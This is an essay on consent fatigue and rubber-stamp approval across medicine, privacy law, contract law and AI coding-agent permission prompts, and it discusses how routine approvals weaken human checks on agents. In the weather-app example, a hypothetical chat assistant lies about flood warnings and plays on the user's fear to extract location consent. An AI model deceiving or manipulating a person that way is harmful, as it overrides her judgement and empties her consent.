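# Consent fatigue and rubber-stamp approval: does a routine yes still count as consent?

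## What consent requires and how a yes can be empty

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them or exceed someone else's authority. Surgeons need it before they operate, websites in the European Union seek it before they track visitors, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts) often stop to ask for it before they act. People who receive many such requests tend to think less about each one, and writers on medical ethics, privacy law and software disagree about whether their yes still counts as consent. A related worry is rubber-stamp approval, in which a person routinely approves what they are supposed to check.

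An ordinary day has many examples. A software developer opens a news site and clicks Accept to get rid of the cookie banner covering the article. She taps Agree to her music app's new terms of service while looking for her shoes, and she lets a weather app use her location. At work, her coding agent is repairing failing tests when it stops for the fortieth time to ask whether to run a command. She selects Yes before she has finished reading the command. *Mindless consent* (Jesudason, 2024), a doctor's blog post about surgery, describes this familiar habit as the passing click or two for a phone update, a cookie notice or more offers by email.

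### What a yes does

Consent changes what other people may do. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this the "moral magic" of consent, because it turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a handshake. In the 2024 law review article *Murky Consent*, Solove borrows the phrase to explain why consent matters so much in privacy law. A company that can point to a customer's agreement gains legitimacy for collecting and using data it would otherwise have no right to.

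Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, describes the change more exactly. A person always consents to some particular act. Her consent changes someone else's duties, whereas a promise binds the person who makes it. It lifts a duty that the other person owed to her, so an act that would have wronged her no longer does. Other objections may remain. For example, a homeowner can let a neighbour cut down a tree in her garden, but the neighbour may still need the council's permission. Consent makes no difference where nobody needed it, as when someone waters their own houseplants. Occasionally a more important consideration overrides the lack of consent, as when someone drives a sick child to hospital in a friend's car without asking the friend.

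The developer's fortieth yes gave the agent authority to run that command on her machine. If the command deletes a week's work, people will point to her yes first.

### The usual conditions, and a yes that meets them

Some yeses fail to work the magic. Philosophers speak of valid consent where a yes succeeds in changing what is permissible, and of invalid consent where it does not. The medical literature generally recognises three conditions of validity, which Ploug and Holm, in *Informed consent and routinisation*, set out as follows. The patient must receive adequate information about the procedure and understand it. She must be competent to think about the consequences and decide. And nobody, whether on the hospital's staff or outside it, may coerce, manipulate or otherwise unduly influence her. Each condition guards against a way in which a choice could come from somewhere other than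 her own plans and values. (Doctors may sometimes proceed without consent, where obtaining it is practically impossible or a weightier ethical reason prevails. Those cases are a separate matter.)

Privacy lawyers use much the same test. For Solove, "meaningful" consent is informed, free of coercion and undue manipulation, and given by someone able to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. He thinks online consent rarely meets this standard. A shopper who lets a retailer track her for a 10% discount knows what she gains, but to judge the drawbacks she would have to know how the retailer's algorithm works and what other data it uses. She also can't bargain over the terms. If he is right, much online consent is already defective for reasons unrelated to tiredness or habit, so cookie banners are a poor place to look for the effect of routine by itself.

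Suppose a man with a chronic illness has had the same blood test every month for six years. He knows what the nurse takes and why, and could explain the risks. He is competent, and the nurse would happily send him home if he declined. When she asks whether he is ready, he is already rolling up his sleeve. All the conditions for consent hold, yet he has not considered today whether he wants the test. Ploug and Holm, who surveyed internet users for signs of the same habit, call such a yes "routinised" and argue that it no longer protects the patient's autonomy. His yes may well be harmless, since he thought the matter through years ago. But he would probably have agreed just as readily if the nurse had added a different test to the form that morning.

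The developer's fortieth yes is harder to classify. The whole command was on her screen, so in one sense she had the information, and she could have understood it in a few seconds, but she may not have. As Ploug and Holm state it, the information condition requires understanding as well as disclosure. A defender of the usual list of conditions can therefore reasonably reply to anyone who thinks it is incomplete that a request nobody reads already fails the information condition. That reply covers her case if she took nothing in. It doesn't cover the man with the blood test, or a developer who reads the command, recognises it, and approves it without wondering whether it belongs to the job she set.

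### The click and the judgement

Other people take a click or a signature to express a judgement that this act, on these terms, is acceptable. When someone clicks or signs without making that judgement, the validity of their consent may depend on whether consent consists in the outward sign or the judgement, which theorists have not settled. *Consent*, an encyclopedia entry (Dougherty, 2021), lists as an open question whether a mental attitude is enough or some outward behaviour is required.

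Some philosophers hold that consent happens in the mind. For Hurd, to consent is to intend that the other person do the act. For Larry Alexander it is to waive one's right to complain about the act, and for Peter Westen it is a state of acquiescence. On all these views, words and clicks only inform the other person of a moral change that has already happened. Others hold that communicating consent brings about the change. John Kleinig, quoted by the philosopher Kent Hurtig, insists that for anyone's moral position to change "a communicative act must have occurred". Hybrid theories require both the attitude and the behaviour, and other theories treat consenting as a performance like promising. In *Permissive consent*, the philosopher Neil Manson criticises all of these theories, some more than others. Against the mental view, he argues that consent changes other people's reasons in a distinctively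 "robust" way, which nobody can do in the mind alone.

Keiser thinks the dispute rests on a mistaken shared assumption that only one thing can play consent's moral role. In her view attitudes and behaviour can each play it, independently and depending on context. Acting against a person's will can wrong her, whatever her behaviour suggested. Acting without good evidence of her will exposes her to a serious risk of being wronged, and that can be wrong in itself, even if she turns out not to have minded. Keiser's central example is sex, and extending her argument to software takes some care.

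If consent is behaviour, the developer consented on the fortieth prompt, since selecting Yes signals agreement and, on Keiser's working definition, a signal need not be accurate. If consent is a mental state, the answer depends on how demanding that state is. Keiser uses a simplified version for illustration, in which a person consents to whatever she does not oppose. By that standard the developer consented to the command before it reached her screen, because she was indifferent to it. Hurd's more demanding version requires intention. Somebody who has not taken in a command can hardly intend that the agent run that particular command, although she may well intend that it carry on with whatever comes next. So a theory that puts consent in the mind does not automatically make a routine yes worthless.

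### Hollow consent and manufactured consent

A recorded yes can fail as consent in two ways. Hollow consent is an outward yes given with little or no judgement. Manufactured consent is a yes produced by influence that overwhelms a person's judgement or covertly bypasses it.

Suppose the weather app requests constant access to the developer's location on two different mornings. On Monday she has already dismissed six dialogs, and she taps Allow as she would have tapped anything in that spot, so her yes is hollow. On Tuesday she is alert and means to refuse. The app's chat assistant has picked up that her house flooded last year. It falsely tells her that flood warnings can't reach her without constant access, and it keeps bringing up the flood until she is too frightened to weigh anything and agrees. This yes is manufactured, but it leaves the same entry in the phone's settings as Monday's.

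Tuesday's yes fails the usual conditions for consent because she was manipulated, and whoever manipulated her did wrong. Monday's yes is harder to judge, because it may have met every condition and perhaps nobody did wrong. She could have used her judgement at any point but did not.

A yes can be both hollow and manufactured. A company might make request after request precisely because worn-down people agree, and when it does, the number of requests is itself a form of influence. Solove says that repeated pestering by hundreds or thousands of organisations can become overwhelming to the point of abuse. Most of the developer's day was different, because four organisations each had their own reason to seek her agreement and none of them controlled the total number of requests.

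### Two meanings of consent fatigue

The phrase "consent fatigue" has two nearly opposite uses. In the literature on biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research, it means that people may stop agreeing if researchers approach them too often. Ploug and Holm distinguish this from routinisation, which makes people more likely to agree to repeated requests. Privacy lawyers use the phrase for something much closer to routinisation. Solove describes people who deliberate less as requests pile up, and who tune them out or agree quickly to make them go away. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the European Union's privacy regulation, writes of "click fatigue", in which consent questions lose their warning effect and people no longer read them. In software, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" for people who stop paying close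 attention to what they approve.

From here on, "consent fatigue" has the meaning privacy lawyers give it: people think less about each request as requests multiply. Someone who clicks Reject All on every banner without looking is as fatigued as someone who always accepts. This kind of fatigue is harder to spot than the biobank kind, which researchers can see in falling participation, because people who have stopped reading may keep saying yes at the same rate or a higher one.

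### Notices, click-throughs and agent prompts

Notice and choice is the prevailing approach to consent in American privacy law. An organisation posts a statement of what it does with personal data, and people count as agreeing if they keep doing business with it or fail to opt out. Solove traces the approach to the late 1990s, when websites began posting such notices voluntarily and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began acting against companies that broke the promises in them. The Commission was optimistic, telling Congress in 1998 that visitors could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen". A year later Congress wrote notices and opt-outs into law for financial institutions. By 2008 the average privacy notice was 2,514 words long, according to a count by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that Solove cites, and notices have grown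 since. Under this approach, customers often give no outward sign of consent and make no judgement about the terms, because they have only failed to object.

A click-through agreement produces a sign of consent, because the user has to press a button or tick a box marked Agree before the software installs or the account opens. Companies usually treat the result as a contract, but Ploug and Holm count habitual agreement to contracts as prima facie evidence of habitual consent, and they observe that later changes to the terms often need no click at all. Contract lawyers have long had to decide what an unread signature commits the signer to. The American scholar Karl Llewellyn gave a well-known answer, that the signer gives "blanket assent" to any fine print that is not unreasonable. European privacy law relies more on the click. It rejects consent by silence, and the Data Protection Board wants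 a separate opt-in for each purpose for which an organisation uses the data, which makes each yes more specific but also requires more of them.

An AI agent's permission prompt interrupts work in progress, just before the agent takes some step. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a typical one. A box titled "Bash command" (Bash is a language for typing instructions to a computer) contains a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can pick Yes; Yes, and don't ask again for commands of that form; Yes, and switch to auto mode; or No. She can attach a comment to a plain Yes or No. After a Yes the agent continues, while a No without a comment usually stops the agent and leaves her to work out what happens next.

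In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops like this before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that prompts put dozens or hundreds of important security decisions in front of developers every day. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that removes most prompts, so it had an interest in making the burden sound heavy, but anyone who leaves an agent running for an afternoon can see the prompts add up. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start that way in ordinary interactive sessions, so the developer who has answered forty prompts is probably working in Manual mode, by her own choice or her employer's. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reduces the number of prompts by limiting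 where the agent can act freely. In its standard setting, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used specification for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Its section on tools recommends, for safety, that a human always be able to refuse an action and that applications show confirmation prompts to keep that human involved, though developers can design the interface as they like. A user at her fortieth prompt may give explicit consent without understanding what she is approving.

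She also does two jobs with each answer. She consents, in the ordinary sense, to something on her own machine, and she checks the agent's work for mistakes, often on behalf of an employer or of customers whose data the command could reach. A careless yes to a cookie banner mostly affects the person who gave it, but when she routinely approves a command, she is rubber-stamping, and the people harmed may never have seen the prompt.

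The developer faced many requests that day, but nobody lied to her or pressured her. Researchers have begun to measure how well machines can persuade people, and a system that could talk anyone into anything would put every yes in doubt, but she encountered no such system. It is hard to isolate the effect of volume because, as Solove points out, requests also tend to arrive at the worst moment, when people want to read the article or get on with their work. Does volume alone empty consent? If so, does that happen by the fortieth request or the fifth, or had years of earlier banners already emptied her first click at breakfast?

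## The case that a habitual yes is not consent

Ploug and Holm think that routine alone can make consent empty. To rule out other causes, they consider a patient who understands the procedure, is competent to decide and faces no pressure from anyone. Doctors obtain consent from patients like this every day, and Ploug and Holm think that even here the practice has a weakness that medical ethicists had paid far too little attention to.

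### Reflection and routine

Ploug and Holm start from the purpose of consent. Asking a patient's permission protects her autonomy by giving her a "space" in which to reflect. They define autonomy as her freedom to form and act on her own reasons without control by health workers or other outside forces. People form their plans and values by reflecting, and they need to reflect again to work out whether a particular procedure would serve those plans. Someone who agrees out of routine skips this reflection. Ploug and Holm call a person's consent or refusal routinised if, and only if, it happens "as an unreflective, habitual act". Routinised consent therefore doesn't protect a patient's autonomy, even if she had the information, the competence and the freedom to say no.

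Whether a habitual yes counts as consent depends a lot on how asking protects people. Asking may prompt them to reflect, but it also gives them a veto. A man who has had the same blood test every month for six years can still refuse it, even if he now rolls up his sleeve without thinking. Ploug and Holm mention this power to refuse, but their argument is about reflection. A critic who thinks the veto matters more can accept everything they say about habit and still hold that the man's consent protects him.

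Ploug and Holm distinguish between habits that cover one kind of decision and habits that spread to different kinds. The man's monthly test is a "materially identical" decision each time. Their example of "materially non-identical" decisions is antenatal care, where a pregnant woman may agree to different blood tests as if they were all the same. Habits that spread look more dangerous because one test may check her iron levels, while another screens for a condition in the fetus and could leave her with a very hard choice. The developer's forty prompts also call for non-identical decisions, since the dialog looks the same each time but the command inside it changes.

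### What Danish internet users reported

To find out whether routinisation happens, Ploug and Holm surveyed Danish internet users, who must repeatedly agree to terms that they can usually read if they want to. The survey, which received 1,372 valid responses, asked whether people read the conditions of use and privacy policies of several kinds of service. The six main categories were installing software, webmail, online banking, shopping, dealing with public authorities and social networking. Of the respondents, 60% did not read the conditions for at least two of the six, and 10% did not read them for any. For privacy policies, the figures were 59% and 14%. People were even less likely to read updates. For online shops, the share who read updates was 36.5 percentage points lower than the share who read the original conditions.

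People who skipped the terms could tick one or more reasons from a list. Between 40% (for health sites) and 72% (for installing software) said that they had to read such terms too often, that the terms were all the same, or both. Ploug and Holm treat these two answers as signs of a general loss of interest that leaves little room for thinking about any specific terms. They are less sure about people who said there was too much to read, who may have been making excuses for a habit or may have cared about the decision but lacked the time.

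Ploug and Holm recruited mainly through Facebook, and their respondents were 29 years old on average and two-thirds women, so the percentages don't describe Danes in general. They say they wanted to learn whether routinisation occurs, and make no claim about exactly how common it is. It could be more common than the figures suggest, because the answers were self-reported. Some respondents may have claimed to read terms because responsible people do, and the questionnaire had no option for "I read some of it". The figures for updates could instead overstate routinisation, because companies often change their terms without asking for a new click and customers may never hear about it.

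For *Routinisation of informed consent in online health care systems* (2015), researchers questioned users of Sundhed.dk, the official portal where Danes can see their patient records after explicitly agreeing to its terms. Of those questioned, 79% had read half or less of the information before using the portal. The main reasons they gave were the length of the information, how often they had to read such things, and a sense that the portal was low risk.

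Neither survey quite tests Ploug and Holm's argument, which concerns a patient who meets every condition for valid consent. A person who agrees without reading usually fails the information condition. The 2015 study concludes that most users did not give informed consent, on the grounds that they had not read the information fully, and it offers routine as the explanation for this. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that habit stops people from informing themselves, although it would take experiments to show that repetition caused the habit. The surveys can't settle whether habit also undermines the consent of someone who is well informed.

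### Too many organisations

A patient on a hospital ward could stop and think, but privacy scholars argue that even a conscientious person couldn't do so often enough on the internet. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2012) uses the term "privacy self-management" for the approach in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use. He objects that far too many organisations collect data for anyone to manage their privacy with each one separately, and even perfect requests would not solve this. Many privacy harms also come from combining data over time. A shop, a phone company and a running app might each ask for something harmless, and someone else might later combine the data. Even if all three requests were honest, short and clear, the customer would have no way of judging the overall risk.

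In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website they visit in a year. They multiplied the number of different sites by the time needed to read one policy. To find the reading time, they counted the words in the policies of the 75 most popular sites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669. The median policy, at 2,514 words, takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education.

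The number of sites was harder to establish, because Nielsen, a market research company, had only weekly and monthly figures. At home, people visited 40 different sites in a week and 119 in a month. Four weeks of entirely new sites would have made 160, so the monthly figure was about 74% of the maximum. McDonald and Cranor assumed that the yearly figure would likewise be 74% of twelve monthly totals. They did the same for browsing at work and arrived at a combined total of 1,462 sites a year. At ten minutes each, that comes to 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

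The assumption about new sites is the shakiest part, and McDonald and Cranor offer it only as a reasonable starting point. Their range for reading is 181 to 304 hours a year. For people who only skim, they estimate 154 hours, based on an online study in which 212 participants took about 6.3 minutes to find one basic fact in a policy. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours for reading, and Solove repeats that number, but 1,462 policies at ten minutes each comes to 244 hours. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, an article from Cranor's university, also gives 244.) Policies have grown longer since. A 2018 count that Solove cites found an average of 3,964 words for the twenty most-used apps. At that length, the same calculation would give about 386 hours, though apps and popular websites are different samples.

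Even people who read the terms might not learn enough to decide, so laziness is too simple an explanation for skipping them. Solove has studied privacy for more than twenty-five years and says he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge a single company properly, he would want to question its engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine the data behind its algorithms.

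The arithmetic doesn't apply to the developer and her coding agent. Spending half a minute on each of her forty prompts would take twenty minutes, which is annoying but possible. Solove's point about consent fatigue fits her better. He writes that "the more that privacy law relies on consent, the less reliable consent becomes". *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes a similar pattern across American law, which has come to rely more on consent even as doubts about its moral force and feasibility have grown.

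### Who pays for all the asking

Before American agencies adopt a rule, they routinely estimate what firms will have to spend to comply. By this measure, making firms disclose a practice and ask permission tends to look cheaper than banning it. In 1993 President Clinton issued an executive order telling agencies to develop the "least burdensome" regulations and to consider giving the public information as an alternative to direct regulation. A White House memorandum of 2010 added that informed choice has value in itself, even if that value is hard to quantify. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, points out that officials ignored the burden this approach would place on consumers.

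The overlooked burden on individuals, which Corren calls the "consent burden", includes the work of gathering information, understanding it and deciding. It continues after a customer clicks to agree, because a firm can use her consent against her in court and leave her with the losses. Corren argues that when regulators lightened the burden on firms, they shifted it to individuals. Regulation that costs too much keeps some firms out of the market, but when consenting well takes too much effort, people end up in bad deals that are hard to leave.

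She wants regulators to count this burden as they count the costs to firms. Before relying on consent, she says, they should ask what harmful conduct they want to prevent, whether the proposed rule prohibits or limits it, whether a firm can get round the rule by obtaining consent, why people would agree to the conduct, and what protection remains after they have agreed. The fourth question is probably the most revealing. Asking people makes sense if those who are well informed and have real alternatives would choose differently from one another, but a regulator learns nothing from their agreement if nearly everyone would agree because refusing is too much trouble.

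Corren would reserve consent for matters that most involve a person's autonomy and use firm rules elsewhere. She cites the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars American employers from obtaining workers' genetic information except in limited circumstances. Critics may find such bans paternalistic, but Corren replies that it is unclear how much individual autonomy remains to protect when firms set the terms and consumers can only accept them.

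### A yes that permits only a little

Corren addresses when to ask, but not how much a particular yes should count. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors whom she and Solove both cite, treat that as a matter of degree. They argue that digital consent is most valid when people face the choice infrequently, can easily picture the harm that might follow, and have good reason to take the choice seriously. Heart surgery meets all three conditions, while a cookie banner meets none. Banners are everywhere, few people can say what harm a tracker might do them, and readers want to get to the article. Agent prompts are more mixed. They are certainly frequent, and although the developer can picture an agent deleting the wrong folder, she may have no idea what could go wrong when it installs an unfamiliar software package.

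Solove turns the idea of degrees into a legal proposal. Lawmakers and courts usually treat consent as a switch that is either on or off. He thinks most privacy consent should count as "murky consent", which lies somewhere in between and gives an organisation only a weak, restricted licence to use someone's data. He would then impose four duties on the organisation:

- It must obtain consent appropriately. A posted notice might be enough for a low-risk use, but riskier uses would need an opt-in, and the riskiest would need warnings and measures that slow people down.
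- It must not thwart people's reasonable expectations. A company that wanted to train AI on its customers' data, where they would not expect this, could not get permission by adding a sentence to its privacy notice.
- It must be loyal, which means putting people's interests before its own.
- It must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to them or to society.

Solove is suspicious even of opt-in consent. After European law began requiring it, he says, more people accepted cookies, mostly to make the banners go away. This gave companies a documented yes, which might embolden them to do more with the data. He would prefer them to know that their permission is shaky and to act cautiously.

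A loyal company that met people's expectations and avoided unreasonable risks would treat them decently even if they had never clicked anything. Solove still sees a role for consent because people want different things. Some gladly trade their data for a discount or want an app to know where they are, and a government that settled every such question for them would leave them little freedom. Under his scheme, people still choose among acceptable deals, but their yes can no longer make an unacceptable deal acceptable. He calls this "consent without magic". He limits his argument to privacy, so anyone who wants to apply it to surgery or to coding agents has to make that case separately.

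### Habits with a decision behind them

Many habits began as decisions. A vegetarian who refuses meat at every dinner doesn't think it over each time, but the refusal is clearly her own. The man with the blood test is in much the same position.

Ploug and Holm partly concede this. Some of their respondents skipped the terms because they had had good experiences with the provider, had heard it recommended, or saw little risk. Ploug and Holm accept that these people may have reflected on the service as a whole without reading its terms. Among social network users, 24% gave only reasons of this sort. Ploug and Holm call this a potentially less severe degree of routinisation, but if these users did reflect, their consent does not seem to fit a definition that requires an unreflective act.

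Under their distinction between identical and non-identical decisions, a person's earlier thinking can cover a request that is the same as one she has already thought about. If the request differs in some way that matters to her, she has not made a decision about it. This suggests that the pregnant woman's yes is flawed because she never decided about that particular test, and that habit only explains why she failed to notice. A good question about any habitual yes is whether the person would have stopped at a request she wanted to refuse. The vegetarian would notice if someone offered her lentils. The developer, at her fortieth prompt, might not notice a command that had nothing to do with her tests.

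It is risky to assume that a decision lies behind the habit of clicking Agree online. Solove rejects some commentators' inference that people who click don't care much about privacy, because people often avoid thinking, at a given moment, about things they care about deeply. People may also have decided on the basis of a mistake. In a Pew Research survey that he cites, 52% wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. He also cites a 2005 study by Nathaniel Good and colleagues, in which people who learned what online terms they had accepted often regretted accepting them. That is good evidence that clicking Agree doesn't reliably express a settled preference, though much of the regret presumably came from never having known the terms.

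### The routine no

Ploug and Holm's definition covers refusals as well as agreements, so if routine voids a yes, it should also void a no. This seems like a serious problem for them, because hardly anyone would conclude that websites may track someone who clicks Reject All on every cookie banner without reflecting.

Under an opt-in rule, however, the problem mostly goes away. The website may not track her without a yes, so its duties are the same whether or not her no counts. Under an opt-out rule such as notice and choice, a company may go ahead until the customer objects, so her objection has to have an effect. If unreflective refusals didn't count, the company could ignore a setting she had switched off years ago out of habit. A doctor could likewise keep asking a patient who always declines a certain test, on the grounds that she had not yet given a considered answer.

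Anyone who discounts routine yeses but respects routine noes needs a reason beyond the lack of reflection. One plausible reason is that wrongly ignoring a no is worse than wrongly ignoring a yes. A person whose yes is ignored usually loses some convenience and can say yes again, but if an organisation ignores her no, it does something to her that she refused and may be unable to undo it. This is a good reason to be careful with doubtful yeses, but it doesn't show that they were never consent.

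### Invalid, or less protective?

For most of their article, Ploug and Holm argue that routinised consent no longer protects autonomy. At the end they make a stronger claim, that routinisation may undermine "the validity of informed consent". The difference matters to the person who relies on the yes. A surgeon who operates on a patient whose consent is invalid generally wrongs her. If the consent is valid but protects her less than it should, the surgeon may have done nothing wrong, although the hospital has a reason to change how its staff ask for it.

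To get from the weaker claim to the stronger one, Ploug and Holm would need a further premise, that consent is valid only if the person reflects on that occasion. They don't defend this premise, and they begin by assuming that the usual conditions of validity are satisfied. People can validly authorise some things without such reflection. A man who has voted for the same party for forty years without opening a manifesto still casts a valid vote. Perhaps consent to surgery demands more than voting does, since the patient's own body is at stake, but that needs an argument. The premise also has the awkward implication that the nurse who takes the monthly blood sample wrongs her patient whenever his mind is elsewhere, though she can't tell by looking at him.

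In *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019), Elettra Bietti makes the stronger claim that nobody can reasonably take consent on online platforms to transform people's rights and obligations morally. In a passage that Solove quotes, she says the platform economy lacks the conditions that give consent this power. That objection would apply even to a customer's first click, before she had formed any habit. The same is true of the strongest grounds for calling online consent invalid, which are that people don't know what they are agreeing to, can't find out in the time they have, and often can't refuse without losing the service. Habit makes these problems worse, but it is harder to show that habit alone could invalidate a yes.

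The weaker claim still matters for the developer. Even if her fortieth yes was valid and gave the agent permission to run the command, her employer and its customers may be relying on it as a sign that someone checked the command. If she approved it out of habit, nobody checked it.

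## The case that an unread yes still counts

American courts have long tended to hold people to agreements they haven't read. Under a rule called the duty to read, a customer who signs a form or clicks Agree accepts all its terms, whether or not she has looked at them. There is no penalty for not reading, but she can't later use that as an excuse. Lawyers who defend this rule know that hardly anyone reads the forms, but they argue that a person can consent to terms without knowing what they are.

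### Judging by the outward act

Suppose a man signs a contract to sell his car, having privately decided to back out if he gets a better offer. The buyer can see the signature but not the private decision. If that decision counted, no buyer could rely on a signature. Courts therefore mostly go by outward acts. Under what lawyers call the objective theory of contract, they ask what a reasonable person in the buyer's position would take the seller's behaviour to mean.

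In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), the legal theorist Randy Barnett uses this idea to defend form contracts, the preprinted kind that a business offers to everyone. He traces much of the hostility towards them to the assumption that a contract is a kind of promise. On that assumption, a form with sixty clauses looks like sixty promises, and it is hard to see how anyone can promise something without knowing what it is. Barnett thinks a contract binds because the parties have shown that they intend to be legally bound. A customer can show that intention towards a whole document at once, much as two neighbours can agree to accept an arbitrator's decision before they know what it will be. He accepts that courts may need to examine some terms in a form more closely than negotiated ones.

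Barnett's view leaves open how much a person can consent to in this way. In *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts*, Ching writes that scholars' answers range from everything except the "radically unexpected" to only what the parties specifically negotiated. Ching argues that signers consent to pay the market price.

Another defence is that the customer chose not to read. Nobody has time to read every form, and customers couldn't change the terms if they did. In *Defending Form Contract Consent*, Barnes (2025) argues that a customer who chooses to sign without reading has made a reasonable choice in these circumstances. She knows the form contains terms she might dislike, and she goes ahead. On this view her autonomy is intact because she decided to take the risk.

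In support, Barnes notes that courts once enforced sealed contracts against illiterate people, and cites recent research suggesting that consumers believe a signature binds them to everything in the form. Neither point gives the moral argument much support. The old cases show what courts were willing to enforce, and consumers who believe they are bound may simply have learned how courts treat them.

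His later article, *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness* (2026), has a better argument. Barnes finds that contract law is full of commitments people make without full knowledge, so unread forms are not the strange exception that critics take them to be. Someone who knows she lacks information and goes ahead anyway usually can't get out of the contract by claiming she was mistaken. For example, a woman who buys a locked trunk at an auction, aware that nobody has looked inside, can't return it when it turns out to hold old newspapers. A contract can also include a separate document by referring to it, even if one party never opens it. Barnes concludes that critics should stop asking whether customers consented and ask which terms the law ought to enforce.

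This reasoning works well for the woman with the trunk, who knew she was gambling, but less well for someone who clicks without noticing that she is agreeing to anything. Preston (2015) says in *Please Note* that online consumers are largely unaware of how far legal terms govern what they do. Unless her click follows from an earlier decision not to read such terms, she did not choose to take a risk, and only the outward act of clicking is left to count as consent.

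### Blanket assent

Karl Llewellyn, the scholar behind the idea of blanket assent, also drafted the part of the American commercial code that governs sales of goods. In the 1960 book where he set out the idea, he conceded that for a form's specific clauses "there is no assent at all". In his view, the customer assents specifically to the broad type of transaction and to the few "dickered" terms, meaning the ones the parties actually settled between them, such as the price. She also gives one blanket assent to the rest of the form, provided its terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not alter or gut the reasonable meaning of the dickered terms.

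Suppose the developer subscribes to a music service for ten dollars a month. Her blanket assent plainly covers a clause that sets the date the service may charge her card, but not one that lets the company charge forty dollars in busy months, since that would make the price she agreed to meaningless.

*Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002), by the law professors Hillman and Rachlinski, explains the unread yes as delegation. Someone who buys a washing machine leaves the choice of parts to the manufacturer, and the law enforces the sale as long as the machine is fit for its ordinary purpose. In the same way, a customer who knows that a form contains standard terms leaves the business to draft reasonable ones. Businesses usually know better than judges how to divide the risks of a sale, so a court that threw out every unread clause could hurt both sides. Hillman and Rachlinski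 admit that most of the terms will favour the business and that the customer couldn't have bargained for better. The comparison with parts is a little generous, because a buyer soon notices a bad bearing, but a harsh clause may have no effect for years.

When online shopping was new, many lawyers wanted new rules for it, but others argued that blanket assent suited the internet well, and most early court decisions fit that view. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a man bought a database on disk, and the software showed him its terms, including a ban on reselling the data, before he could use it. He could have returned the disk for a refund, but he clicked through, and the court held him to the ban. Another court refused to enforce terms that America Online showed customers only after they had clicked "I agree" and installed the software. Courts have been warier of terms that sit behind a link and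 require no click. One court declined to hold users to Netscape's linked licence because the link looked more like an invitation to read than notice of a contract.

So a customer needs a reasonable opportunity to read the terms, though everyone expects her not to use it. Snyder and Mirabito (2019), in *Boilerplate*, call this the "opportunity to ignore" and describe two lawsuits that depended on it. A driver in Cleveland clicked a link that incorporated Uber's terms. A driver in Chicago had an Uber representative set up his account and click for him. Neither man knew the terms, but when they sued, Uber could hold only the Cleveland driver to them. Snyder and Mirabito reasonably ask why fair terms wouldn't bind both drivers, and why unfair terms would bind either.

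### What a blanket yes leaves out

Defenders of unread consent don't think it covers everything. Courts can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, and they usually look for two kinds of fault, a distinction that comes from the law professor Arthur Leff. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the business got the customer's agreement, such as by pressure or by hiding a harsh clause in fine print. Substantive unconscionability concerns the content of the clause. In one case that Hillman and Rachlinski cite, a computer company's form required the buyer to arbitrate disputes and pay $4,000 in advance, only half of which she could get back if she won. The court found this substantively unconscionable.

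A second limit comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under its section 211(3), a term is not part of the agreement if the business has reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed had she known about it. This can apply even if the business did not hide the term. But surprise alone is not enough. The official commentary mentions terms that are bizarre or oppressive, that defeat the purpose of the deal, or that conflict with what the parties actually bargained for.

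As written, the section depends on what the business had reason to believe. Arizona's courts, which by 1997 had decided about half of the cases on it, shifted the test to what the customer reasonably expected. Insurance law has a similar doctrine. In an Iowa case, a policy covered burglary but defined it as requiring visible marks of forced entry on the outside of the building. The thieves left none, but the court made the insurer pay because ordinary people don't understand burglary that way.

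With these limits in place, an unread yes has some of the narrowness that Solove wants for his "murky" consent, although Llewellyn starts from the opposite presumption, that the terms stand unless something is wrong with them. The limits also give customers much of the protection that people usually expect from consent. A court that enforces a reasonable clause and strikes out an outrageous one is relying on its own judgement, because the customer never judged the clause. Hillman and Rachlinski see nothing wrong with this. They say that blanket assent means only that the customer chose to enter a transaction that came with a package of reasonable, if mostly unfavourable, terms.

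### Can a few readers protect everyone?

Some economists and lawyers hope that the market will keep unread terms decent without much help from courts. In their "informed minority" argument, they assume that a business offers every customer the same form and can't tell who reads it. If enough readers walk away because of a bad clause, the business loses more from their leaving than it gains from the clause, so it drops it. Customers who never read the form then get fair terms too.

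Whether this works depends on how many people read. Suppose a company earns $20 on each sale and a harsh clause would save it $1 per customer. If a fraction *r* of customers would read the clause and leave, the company gains (1 − *r*) × $1 and loses *r* × $20 per potential sale, on average. These are equal when *r* is 1/21, so the clause is profitable as long as fewer than about 5% of customers would leave over it.

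Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tested the argument in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) by tracking how many of the 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies opened the licence agreement. Snyder and Mirabito report that only about 0.1% of online buyers clicked on the terms, and that 90% of those spent less than two minutes there. By those figures, about one buyer in ten thousand spent two minutes or more on them. The study looked at many variables and found no situation in which a significant number of buyers spent a significant amount of time on the terms.

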